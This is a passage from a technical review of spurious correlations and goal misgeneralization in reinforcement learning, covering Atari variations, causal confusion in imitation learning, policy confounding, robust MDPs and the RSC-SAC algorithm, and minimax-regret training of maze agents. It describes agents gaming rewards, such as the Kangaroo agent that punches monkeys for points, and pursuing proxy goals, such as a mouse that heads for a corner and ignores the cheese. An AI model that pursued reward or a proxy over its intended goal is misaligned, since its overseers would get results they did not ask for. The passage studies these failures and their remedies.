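In Kangaroo, for example, a mother kangaroo must climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 in a simplified version without the monkeys and their coconuts. Punching monkeys earns more total reward than climbing to the joey, so this version removed the agent's main source of points. The agent had learned to do what earned more reward, so its failure is closer to reward hacking than to a spurious correlation. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the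 joey, their SCoBots completed the level.

Removing the monkeys also doesn't necessarily make the game easier to learn. In the earlier *HackAtari* experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO directly on the version without monkeys for 10 million frames, and the agent still scored 0. The same happened in Donkey Kong without its rolling barrels. People know that they should climb, but an agent that learns by trial and error may never reach the top and collect its first reward. A score of 0 from an agent trained on the original game is therefore weak evidence that it learned a shortcut. On most of the other variations in those experiments, including a Ms. Pac-Man maze, retraining recovered much or all of the lost score, which makes the original training a more likely cause of those failures.

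In the game Boxing, turning the agent's own boxer red cut PPO's score from 99 to −1. The agents receive greyscale images, so the change altered the boxer's brightness, and the network may no longer have recognized which boxer was its own. The agent relied on appearance, but this looks more like a capability failure than the pursuit of another goal.

The comparison with people has weaknesses too. Everyone played the variation last, so their scores may have been raised by practice or lowered by tiredness. The players could also learn during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Blüml and colleagues note that Atari games are visually simple and may not represent realistic tasks, and that future agents may overfit to these particular variations. They also note that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop hard to interpret.

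### Copying an expert

One might expect agents that learn by trial and error to discover such mistakes, because they can act and observe what follows. Imitation learning lacks this advantage, because it trains a policy to copy an expert's actions from recordings.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of the driver, the light is on whenever the driver is already braking, so the rule "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's actions very well. A policy that learns this rule fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. A policy that cannot see the dashboard drives better, even though it has less information. Mistaking an effect of an action for its cause in this way is known as causal confusion, and it can also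 affect rewards learned from human preferences.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action as a small number on the screen in Pong and two other Atari games. Experts often repeat an action, so the number helps to predict the next one. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted the expert's moves more accurately than one without it on recordings not used in training, but it scored lower when it played. The usual check, accuracy on such recordings, therefore favoured the worse policy. They cite a similar result from simulated driving, where policies given the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better but had about twice as many collisions.

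Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its input features. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, each giving a different policy. For a car that receives only "pedestrian ahead" and "brake light on", the four subsets are neither feature, either one alone, and both. A few test drives would show that the policy using only the pedestrian does best. If an expert is available, the method can instead run a mixture of the policies to collect situations, then ask the expert what to do in those where the policies disagree most. This needed far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of repeatedly consulting an expert.

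*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these experiments used simplified environments with a misleading feature added on purpose. Its method needs no test drives, but it handles only policies that copy the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to direct the policy to the relevant parts of the image. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known form of causal confusion has needed either its own fix or burdensome questions to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

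### Exploration and its limits

A reinforcement learning agent tries out its behavior during training. A car that braked only when its brake light was already on would crash and lose reward, so training would correct it. But the agent has to try the actions that expose the mistake. *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (2021) demonstrates that causal confusion can survive trial and error when the agent explores too little, and that even a mild distribution shift can then cause a catastrophic failure.

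This happened even with algorithms that have PAC-MDP guarantees, which means that, with high probability, they act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The guarantee applies to the training environment, where a policy can be almost optimal without distinguishing the cause of a reward from something that always accompanies it. The paper proposes an exploration strategy that tests hypotheses about causes by acting on them. This strategy avoided causal confusion better than existing methods in a range of tasks.

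Exploration can help only if some available action breaks the correlation. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996 even when the agent moved at random. The opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does, so more exploration would hardly have weakened the correlation. Breaking it required changing the game or the agent's inputs.

### Habits that create a correlation

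An agent's own behaviour can also create correlations that would not appear in random play. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. Once an agent settles on a good route, it keeps meeting the same situations in the same order. Features that were independent while it explored become correlated, and the network can learn to ignore a feature that it will need if something pushes it off the route.

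A small game described in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates this. The game takes place in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6. Suppose a key is in cell 0 and the agent opens a door by moving right from cell 6, which ends the run. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 with the key and 0 without it, and every step subtracts 0.01. The agent can see which cell it is in and whether it has the key. In training it always starts in cell 2.

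The best route takes two steps left to the key, six steps right to cell 6 and one more through the door. These nine steps give a return of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. On this route, the agent passes through cells 1 and 2 both with and without the key, so it has to check. From cell 3 onwards it always has the key, and checking makes no difference. Two rules therefore do equally well in training:

| Rule | Start in cell 2 | Start in cell 6 |
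|---|---|---|
| Go left without the key and right with it | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| The same in cells 0 to 2, but always go right from cell 3 on | 0.91 | −0.01 |

If the agent starts in cell 6 instead and follows the first rule, it takes six steps left, six steps back and one through the door, for a return of 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. If it follows the second rule, it goes straight through the door without the key. The corridor, the reward and the observations are the same as before.

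While the agent is still exploring, it sometimes reaches cell 6 without the key and earns nothing there, so its location doesn't reliably show whether it has the key. As the agent learns to play well, it stops making those runs, and its location becomes perfectly correlated with having the key.

The formal definition compares two rewards. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state $s$ that the policy uses, here only the location. The policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

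$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(\text{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward the agent meets while following its policy. On the right, "do" means that someone sets the location by hand and allows every state that shares it. Leaving out the step cost, moving right from cell 6 earns 1 on the left side. On the right side it earns 1 or 0, depending on whether the agent has the key.

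Suau and colleagues trained agents on three small grid games, including a version of this one in which the agent must remember whether it has picked up the key. PPO's score in the altered test games rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on a route. DQN, which also learns from older, stored experience, kept doing well in both the original and altered games. The store has to be large enough to hold runs from before the agent settled on a route. In a maze game where a patch of ice pushes the agent onto another path, DQN did well with a store of 100,000 steps but got worse with 10,000. Continuing to take random actions 10% of the time made up for the smaller store.

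PPO learns only from its latest policy's experience, so the researchers replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the icy maze but not in the game with the key, probably because an agent that starts beside the key seldom reaches the far end without it by taking a few random steps.

Suau's later paper argues that using advantages, a common part of such algorithms, also helps. Training then reinforces an action by its advantage, which is the return that follows minus what the agent expects in that situation, rather than by the return alone. If 99% of the agent's experience in cell 6 is moving right with the key, the formula multiplies the update for that case by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. A case that makes up 1% of the experience, such as arriving without the key, gets a factor of 0.99, so rare cases that contradict the habit count for more. In three simple games,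 only the agents trained with advantages coped with unfamiliar routes. But PPO, which normally uses advantages, still failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau reports that details such as the batch size and the rescaling of advantages make a large difference.

All this evidence on policy confounding comes from small grid games, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strongly it affects realistic tasks. Their remedies also don't work for every spurious correlation. Stored experience protected DQN in the grid games, but its performance fell as much as PPO's against Pong's lazy enemy. Old experience helps when it predates the correlation, but the opponent in Pong had followed the ball since the first frame.

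## Driving and robot-arm tasks with a hidden common cause

A self-driving car cannot add traffic to a dark road to see what happens, so exploration helps as little here as it did in Pong. Ding and colleagues therefore train the policy on situations that might arise if the hidden common cause of brightness and traffic behaved differently. They adapt the robust Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of training for an uncertain environment.

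### A ball around the training environment

An ordinary Markov decision process has one set of transition probabilities, and a robust one has many. Let $P^0_{s,a}$ be the distribution of next states in training after action $a$ in state $s$. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within a distance $\sigma$ of it:

$$\mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^0_{s,a}) = \{P_{s,a} : \rho(P_{s,a}, P^0_{s,a}) \le \sigma\}.$$

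This set is a ball of radius $\sigma$ under the distance $\rho$. A common choice of $\rho$ is total variation, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

Training then looks for the policy whose worst expected return over the set is best:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}^{\sigma}(P^0)} J(\pi; P).$$

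*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this max-min problem as the classical form of robust reinforcement learning. Other methods treat the reward as uncertain, or choose training environments by regret.

A small ball is suitable when the simulator's errors are small. Suppose a simulated robot never slips, but engineers expect the real floor to be slightly slippery. With $\sigma = 0.1$, training has to allow for a slip on up to 10% of steps, so the policy learns to keep away from ledges.

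A total variation ball around the training distribution fits the driving example badly. Suppose that in training the next stretch of road is bright and busy half the time, and dark and empty the other half. In use, it is dark and busy half the time, and bright and empty the other half. The two distributions share no outcomes, so their total variation distance is 1. A ball large enough to contain the new distribution therefore contains every possible distribution, including one in which a lorry blocks the lane at every step. A policy trained for that worst case might never drive at all. A ball with a radius of 0.1 excludes the new distribution but still allows a blocked lane on 10% of steps, which makes the policy cautious about a change that will never happen.

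The size of a change to camera images is also a poor guide to how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues had a robot insert a battery into a computer mouse, using a policy that controls the robot from images and instructions. Blurring changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its normal level. A change in brightness altered the same images seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

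### Uncertainty about the common cause

Ding and colleagues place the uncertainty on the hidden cause. Their state-confounded Markov decision process adds a confounder $c_t$, which the agent cannot observe. At each step, the environment draws $c_t$ from a distribution $P^c$, and every part $i$ of the next state may depend on it:

$$c_t \sim P^c, \qquad s^i_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{P}^i(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, c_t).$$

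In the driving example, the state includes brightness and the number of nearby cars, while the hidden confounder $c_t$ could represent the time of day and what is happening in town. The reward depends only on the state and the action. Averaging over $c_t$ gives an ordinary Markov decision process, so the agent gets no evidence during training that a confounder exists.

The robust version keeps the mechanisms $\mathcal{P}^i$ fixed and draws the ball around $P^c$. Its aim is the best worst-case return over all distributions of the confounder within that ball:

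$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P:\, \rho(P, P^c) \le \sigma} J(\pi; P).$$

More concerts would change how often dark roads are busy, but they would not make lorries appear from nowhere. The radius can therefore be large without making the policy overly cautious. Ding and colleagues prove that this problem always has an optimal policy.

*Robust Situational Reinforcement Learning in Face of Context Disturbances* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) narrows the uncertainty set differently, by allowing changes only in features that the agent's actions do not affect, such as customer demand in a warehouse or the speed of the car ahead. In robot control and inventory tasks, its method performed better under such changes than existing robust methods, which guard against changes in the whole environment.

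### How far the standard robust policy can fall short

Ding and colleagues also prove that the choice of uncertainty set can greatly affect worst-case return. Their theorem covers runs of $T$ steps, with $T$ at least 2, in which each step earns between 0 and 1, so the maximum return is $T$. It assumes that the confounder has two values and that total variation measures distance. If the ball around the confounder's distribution has a radius above 1/2, there are environments in which the standard robust policy's worst-case return over that ball is at least $T/8$ below that of the best policy for the confounded problem. This holds whatever the radius of the standard method's own ball.

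The proof uses a small environment whose state is two digits, each 0 or 1, starting at 00. On the first step, the confounder sets the first digit and the agent's action sets the second, and neither changes after that. The agent earns a reward of 1 on each step where the digits match and 0 otherwise. In training the confounder is always 0, so choosing 0 gives the maximum return.

A standard robust method also chooses 0. Its uncertainty ball allows the same share of probability to move to a worthless state after either action, so the action that was better in training stays better. (At a radius of 1 the actions tie, and the proof assumes that the policy still picks 0.) If the confounder can be 1 with a probability of up to $\sigma$, this policy has a worst-case expected return of $1 + (T-1)(1-\sigma)$. A policy that picks each action with equal probability has an expected return of $1 + (T-1)/2$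 regardless of the confounder. With $T = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.75$, the worst-case expected return is 25.75 for the robust policy and 50.5 for the random one.

The difference between them is $(T-1)(\sigma - 1/2)$, which approaches 0 as $\sigma$ approaches 1/2, so this example does not support the $T/8$ bound over the theorem's whole range. The proof lets the confounder be 1 with probability 3/4, which requires a radius of at least 3/4.

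In this example, the robust policy also does worse in the training environment, where its coin flip earns 50.5 instead of 100. Since the confounder is never 1 in training, no algorithm could learn from the training data what would happen if it were. The theorem compares ideal policies that already incorporate this information, which a practical algorithm has to guess.

### The RSC-SAC algorithm

Ding and colleagues' algorithm, RSC-SAC, makes this guess by recombining situations the agent has already encountered. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages randomness in the agent's actions. Each stored sample contains a state, an action, the next state and the reward.

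When the algorithm draws a batch of samples for training, it selects a fraction $\beta$ of them to modify. In each selected sample, it picks one part $i$ of the state at random and replaces its value with the value from another sample in the batch. The donor is the sample $k$ that maximizes

$$\frac{(s^i_t - s^i_k)^2}{\sum_{j \neq i} (s^j_t - s^j_k)^2}.$$

The numerator favours a donor that differs in the chosen part, and the denominator favours one that is similar in everything else.

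Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cube, and in training every cube on the left half of the table is green and every cube on the right half is red. Write the colour as 0 for green and 1 for red, and the cube's position as a number from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The algorithm has chosen to change the colour of a green cube at 0.45. An otherwise identical red cube at 0.55 scores $1/0.1^2 = 100$, while one at 0.95 scores $1/0.5^2 = 4$. The algorithm takes the colour from the cube at 0.55, which gives a red cube at 0.45, on the half of the table where red cubes never appeared in training.

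The next state and reward in that sample are now out of date, since they still describe a green cube. A learned model predicts new ones from the changed state and the original action. It contains a causal graph $G$, a table of zeros and ones that determines which inputs the model may use for each prediction. The inputs are the parts of the state and the action, and the outputs are the parts of the next state and the reward. The algorithm learns the graph together with the rest of the model by minimizing

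$$\|s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}\|^2 + (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2 + \lambda \|G\|_p,$$

where the hats mark predictions. The last term penalizes links, so the model tends to drop inputs it can do without, such as the cube's colour when predicting its movement.

Finally, SAC trains the policy on the whole batch of real and modified samples. In the cube task, swaps mixed up the colours whether or not the model included the graph, but the cubes' positions stayed similar to those in the real data only when it did.

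The algorithm trains on a broad range of recombined states, without estimating the confounder or searching for its worst distribution. This only approximates the max-min problem, so the theorem does not guarantee how well the algorithm will work.

### Results on eight tasks

Ding and colleagues built eight tasks to test this, four in the driving simulator Carla and four with a simulated robot arm. Each task has a pattern that holds throughout training and changes in the test. For example, the test roads are busy in the evening and empty by day, and pedestrians cross when the light is red. In the Behavior task, another car always accelerates in training but slows down in the test to block the agent's car.

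The table gives the rewards in these shifted tests, scaled so that ordinary SAC's reward in the training environment is 1.00. The noise method adds Gaussian noise to the states during training, to approximate the ball-shaped uncertainty set of a robust Markov decision process. ATLA trains against an adversary that distorts what the agent observes, and DBC learns a representation that should leave out irrelevant features.

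| Task | Pattern in training | SAC | Noise | ATLA | DBC | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Busy roads by day, empty ones in the evening | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| CarType | Slow trucks, fast motorcycles | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Lift | Green cube on the left, red cube on the right | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Wipe | Direction of the dirty strip matches the side a cube is on | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.85 |
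| Behavior | The other car always accelerates | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only when the light is green | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Stack | Cube and target plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Door | Low handle on a near door, high handle on a far one | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC did best on every task, and on five it roughly matched the reward SAC earned without a shift. In the training environments, it earned 0.92 to 1.06 times SAC's reward, though it learned more slowly. Stack and Door remained difficult, and their results varied considerably (0.77 ± 0.20 and 0.61 ± 0.17).

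The standard robust methods sometimes did worse than SAC, which had no robust training. In Crossing, SAC kept 0.81 of its reward, compared with 0.61 for ATLA and 0.47 for the noise method. Ding and colleagues conclude that preparing for the wrong kind of change can do harm. Part of the noise method's gap already existed in training, where it earned only 0.78 on Crossing, but its score also fell further than SAC's after the shift.

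These methods do work against the disturbances they were designed for. With a little random noise in the cube-lifting task, SAC's score fell to 0.77, while a policy trained with the same amount of noise scored 0.96 and RSC-SAC scored 0.94. With ten times as much noise, SAC scored 0.46 and none of the robust policies scored above 0.51.

A much larger comparison by Chen and colleagues supports a more favourable view of robust training in general. They tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions, including changes in physics and faulty sensors. The robust algorithms did better on average at every level of severity, but their lead on a normalized scale fell from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe. Methods did not reliably do best under the kind of change they were designed to handle.

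Ding and colleagues designed their benchmark alongside their algorithm, and most of the other methods were not made for reversed patterns, so RSC-SAC's lead may not be as large on other tests. Ding and colleagues' project page lists the code as "coming soon", but Chen and colleagues' open-source library includes an implementation.

### Which parts of the algorithm mattered

Ding and colleagues removed one component at a time and repeated three of the shifted tests.

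| Version | Lift | Behavior | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RSC-SAC | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Without the swaps | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Without the causal graph | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Without the predictive model | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary SAC | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Removing the swaps hurt performance the least, although they are the step that deliberately breaks the correlation. Even without them, the algorithm did much better than SAC on Lift and Behavior, so much of the gain seems to come from training on the predictions of a model that uses few inputs.

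Sparsity alone does not explain the results, however. Penalizing the weights of SAC's first layer, which encourages the network to ignore inputs, helped when one of the two correlated features was irrelevant, like the colour of the cube. It did not help in tasks such as Stack, where the positions of both the cube and the plate matter, so the network has to learn to handle new combinations of them.

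The proportion of modified samples did not need careful tuning, since anything from about 20% to 70% worked well both with and without a shift. At 1% the algorithm behaved almost like SAC, and above 80% it did badly in both settings because the policy became too cautious.

### Invariant representations

Engineers who control the simulator can address the problem directly with domain randomization, varying brightness and traffic independently during training so that neither predicts the other. Ding and colleagues compare this to a randomized controlled trial, but note that it is usually impossible in the real world and that complex systems have so many factors that it isn't obvious which ones to vary.

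The main alternative is to let the training data vary and learn a representation that keeps only what stays useful throughout. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) defines the goal for a robot policy. If $u$ is the causal feature, such as the shape and position of an object, and $v$ is a shortcut feature, such as the background, then the policy should satisfy

$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u).$$

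In other words, changing the background should not change the action.

Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for such features by comparing several training environments and finding a representation on which the same predictor is best in all of them. Suppose the marked shelf is blue in 90% of runs in one warehouse and 60% in another. A predictor based on colour should be 90% confident in the blue shelf in the first warehouse and 60% confident in the second, so no single colour-based predictor is best in both. A predictor based on the mark is correct in both, so the method keeps the mark and drops the colour. If the marked shelf were blue in every run in both warehouses, comparing them would not help separate the mark from the colour.

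Researchers have adapted this idea to reinforcement learning with the block Markov decision process. This model assumes that each camera image comes from exactly one hidden state, so an encoder could in principle recover that state from the image. The images may also contain irrelevant details that differ between environments, which a representation of only the hidden state would leave out.

Bisimulation defines more precisely what can be left out. Two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. A distance between states $x$ and $y$ turns this into a matter of degree:

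$$d(x, y) = \max_a \left( |R(x,a) - R(y,a)| + \gamma\, W_d(P(\cdot \mid x,a), P(\cdot \mid y,a)) \right).$$

$W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Two states that differ only in whether a cube is red or green have distance 0, because colour affects neither the reward nor how the cube moves. DBC trains an encoder so that distances between encoded states match distances of this kind.

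DBC did poorly on Ding and colleagues' tasks. Its low scores on the robot-arm tasks after the shift are hard to interpret because it had barely learned those tasks, scoring between 0.01 and 0.31 even in the training environment. It had learned the driving tasks reasonably well, but its score still fell after the shift, from 0.78 to 0.16 on Behavior and from 0.86 to 0.45 on CarType.

Two features of the test put it at a disadvantage. First, Ding and colleagues point out that invariant methods generally assume access to several environments in which the confounder differs, but here the pattern held throughout training. If the training data never include a red cube on the left, nothing directly trains the encoder to treat it like a green one. Second, both correlated features matter in half of the tasks, so a correct representation would have to keep both.

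Engineers can also choose the features themselves. In an experiment in the 2025 survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the policy receives only features that causally affect the task. Unlike a penalty, this guarantees that the policy cannot use other features. But the engineers must choose correctly, and *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) warns that which visual details matter to a robot depends on the task and even on the current state. If engineers wrongly assume that a detail doesn't matter, the representation may lose information that the robot needs.

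### When a swap goes wrong

Swapping features carries a similar risk. When a robot is holding a cube, the heights of the gripper and the cube are causally connected. If the algorithm takes the cube's height from another sample, the cube may float beside the gripper. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swaps sometimes break real causal links, which reduces performance.

*Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) presents a more selective method, CAIAC. Like RSC-SAC, it uses counterfactual data augmentation, which creates samples of what might have happened in a different situation. CAIAC works with a fixed set of recordings and needs no further practice in the environment.

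Their example is a robot that learns kitchen tasks from demonstrations in which the microwave is always opened before a sliding cabinet. The robot may then fail to open the cabinet when the microwave is closed. CAIAC can combine a recording of the robot sliding the cabinet with a closed microwave from another recording. It does this only if the robot's action has little influence on the microwave at that moment. For an object $j$, the measure of influence is

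$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A \mid S = s),$$

the mutual information between the action $A$ and the object's next state $S'_j$. It is zero if knowing the action would not help to predict what happens to the object. If the value is below a threshold in both recordings, CAIAC swaps the object's current and next states together. The next state therefore comes from real data, whereas RSC-SAC has to predict it.

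CAIAC would leave the held cube alone because the robot's actions affect it. It assumes that objects rarely affect each other and that the state is already divided into separate objects. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the new samples may be physically impossible. They report better performance in unfamiliar situations on simulated kitchen, pushing and lifting tasks.

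RSC-SAC can also fail when two features predict the reward equally well. If the marked shelf is always blue in training, a sparse model could predict the reward from either the mark or the colour, and the penalty on links does not favour the mark. A model that relied on colour would give swapped samples the wrong rewards, and training on those samples would reinforce the mistake. The cube-lifting task avoids this problem because the cube's exact position varies within each half of the table, so colour is a poor substitute for position.

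The mathematical model also assumes that the confounder affects the reward only through the state. It would not cover a delivery robot that received a higher reward per parcel on certain days, unless the robot could observe which days those were.

### Images and real robots

Ding and colleagues tested RSC-SAC only on tasks whose states are short lists of numbers, with 12 to 24 numbers in the driving tasks and 22 to 110 in the robot-arm tasks. The causal graph for Stack, the task with the largest state, has 114 inputs and 111 outputs, or 12,654 possible links. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) uses an encoder that turns camera images into 153,600 numbers. A graph between two such sets of numbers would have about 24 billion possible links. Swapping one of those numbers would also be unlikely to represent a meaningful change,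 such as a different cube colour.

That paper's method instead learns which image features a policy should use while training the policy to imitate demonstrations. There are $2^{153{,}600}$ possible selections of features, so the method can try only a tiny fraction of them. The resulting policy still generalized better than policies trained with domain randomization or with the method the paper extends.

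Most of the recent work on images also concerns imitation, where demonstrations can contain the same kind of hidden pattern. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) deliberately introduced one. All 20 demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate used the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, while all 20 with a watermelon used the right camera and no tablecloth. A policy trained on both sets could recognize the task from the tablecloth and ignore the instruction.

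*CUPID* (2025) describes a test in which a real robot pulls a book from a shelf. The robot should pull the book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book is lying on top of it. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour. The researchers estimated how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's failures and removed the worst half. The most harmful ones showed a horizontal pull in front of a white background, the background used in the test. After training on the remaining demonstrations, the robot succeeded 84% of the time. A rival method, which trained classifiers to recognize failed attempts, appeared to attribute failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

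This approach needs demonstrations that go against the pattern, since removing data cannot create a missing combination. To decide which ones to add, *It's Not Just More Demos* proposes comparing pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and prioritizing new demonstrations where that detail changes the robot's action.

Invariant representations have also improved on images since DBC. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains a robot policy to predict a representation of what will happen next while suppressing visual details irrelevant to the task. On a benchmark with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise, it had the highest average success rate among methods with the same inputs, and its performance fell substantially less. These are changes in appearance,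 though, and ignoring appearance would not by itself solve a task like Stack, where the robot meets a new combination of features that all matter.

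## Maze agents trained on the levels where they fall furthest short

RSC-SAC had to construct red cubes on the left half of the table because its training data contained none. A program that generates training levels may already produce such rare combinations, but not often enough for the agent to learn from them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. They propose training the mouse mostly on levels where its return falls furthest short of the best possible return. A mouse that goes to the corner regardless of where the cheese is does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so it is trained on more of those levels until it learns to look for the cheese.

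### Distinguishing levels

A level $\theta$ is a complete layout of the game, including the walls and the starting positions of the mouse and the cheese. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true reward. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training on such levels cannot penalize a mouse for heading to the corner.

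In a $C$-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. The definition requires only one such policy because others may do well by luck. For example, if walls cut off the corner, every policy is equally good at the proxy goal, including one that goes to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the distribution shift by the share of distinguishing levels, which is $\alpha$ in training and a larger $\beta$ in deployment. In the blue-shelf warehouse, $\alpha$ was 0 and $\beta$ was 0.75. The shift is dangerous when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

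### What ordinary training tolerates

Ordinary training is meant to find the policy with the highest average return over the training levels, but in practice it only gets close. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training can end with any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than $\beta C$ of true return there.

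The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance. If it loses 0.8 on each distinguishing level, its average loss is only

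$$0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.008.$$

In deployment with $\beta = 0.9$, the same mouse loses $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The tolerance would rule out this mouse only if distinguishing levels made up more than $0.02 / 0.8 = 2.5\%$ of training.

The theorem shows only that training may end with such a policy. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why it might. They trained a mouse on a grid with no inner walls, where the cheese was in the corner in some episodes and in a random place in the others. In a typical training run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. It later headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and went straight to the cheese only at the end. The changes were abrupt, and an estimate of the policy's complexity rose on average from about 28 to 126 and then to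 329.

Their theory describes an idealized learner that trades performance against simplicity. It prefers the simpler policy until the number of runs $n$ satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\text{extra complexity of the better policy}}{\text{extra return lost by the simpler policy}}.$$

Suppose the better policy is more complex by 200. If the simpler policy loses 0.1 per run on average, the learner switches to the better one after about 20,000 runs. If the levels that distinguish the two policies are ten times rarer, the average loss is 0.01 and the learner switches after about 250,000 runs. The mouse could therefore keep going to the corner for a long time when the cheese is rarely elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues have not established how closely ordinary training follows this idealized learner, though the order of the stages in their experiment fits the theory.

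### Why the objective is regret

The regret of a policy in a level is the difference between the best possible return there and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta),$$

where $V$ is the expected return on the true reward. Minimax regret training seeks the policy whose highest regret is lowest:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi; \Lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels, and $G(\pi; \Lambda)$ is the policy's average regret over it. A second program, the adversary, picks the mixture with the highest regret, and the agent trains on that mixture.

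Max-min training, which the robust methods in the driving example use, would instead have the adversary pick the levels with the lowest return. This works badly if some levels are impossible. Consider a mouse that always heads for the corner:

| Level | Best possible return | Return of the mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
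| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The level with the highest regret has the cheese within reach but away from the corner. Choosing the level with the lowest return would instead select one where no mouse can reach the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing from training on it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested adversaries that minimized return. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels these adversaries stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the levels the generator made with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from.

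With regret as the objective, the mouse that loses 0.8 can no longer pass. Its regret averages 0.008 over the training levels, but an adversary that picks only distinguishing levels raises it to 0.8, far above the tolerance of 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever the value of $\beta$.

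Because the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can take the best route in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. If the adversary only finds mixtures whose regret is within 0.05 of the highest, the guaranteed limit rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

Conversely, any policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible mixture also has a worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable. Other training methods might find such a policy, but it would also be an acceptable solution under minimax regret training.

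### How the adversary finds its levels

Unsupervised environment design methods choose or create training levels to suit the agent. Researchers developed most of them to speed up learning and make agents more capable, not to correct the agents' goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two of these methods with domain randomization, the standard approach, which draws each batch of levels at random from a fixed mixture. All three methods trained the agent with PPO.

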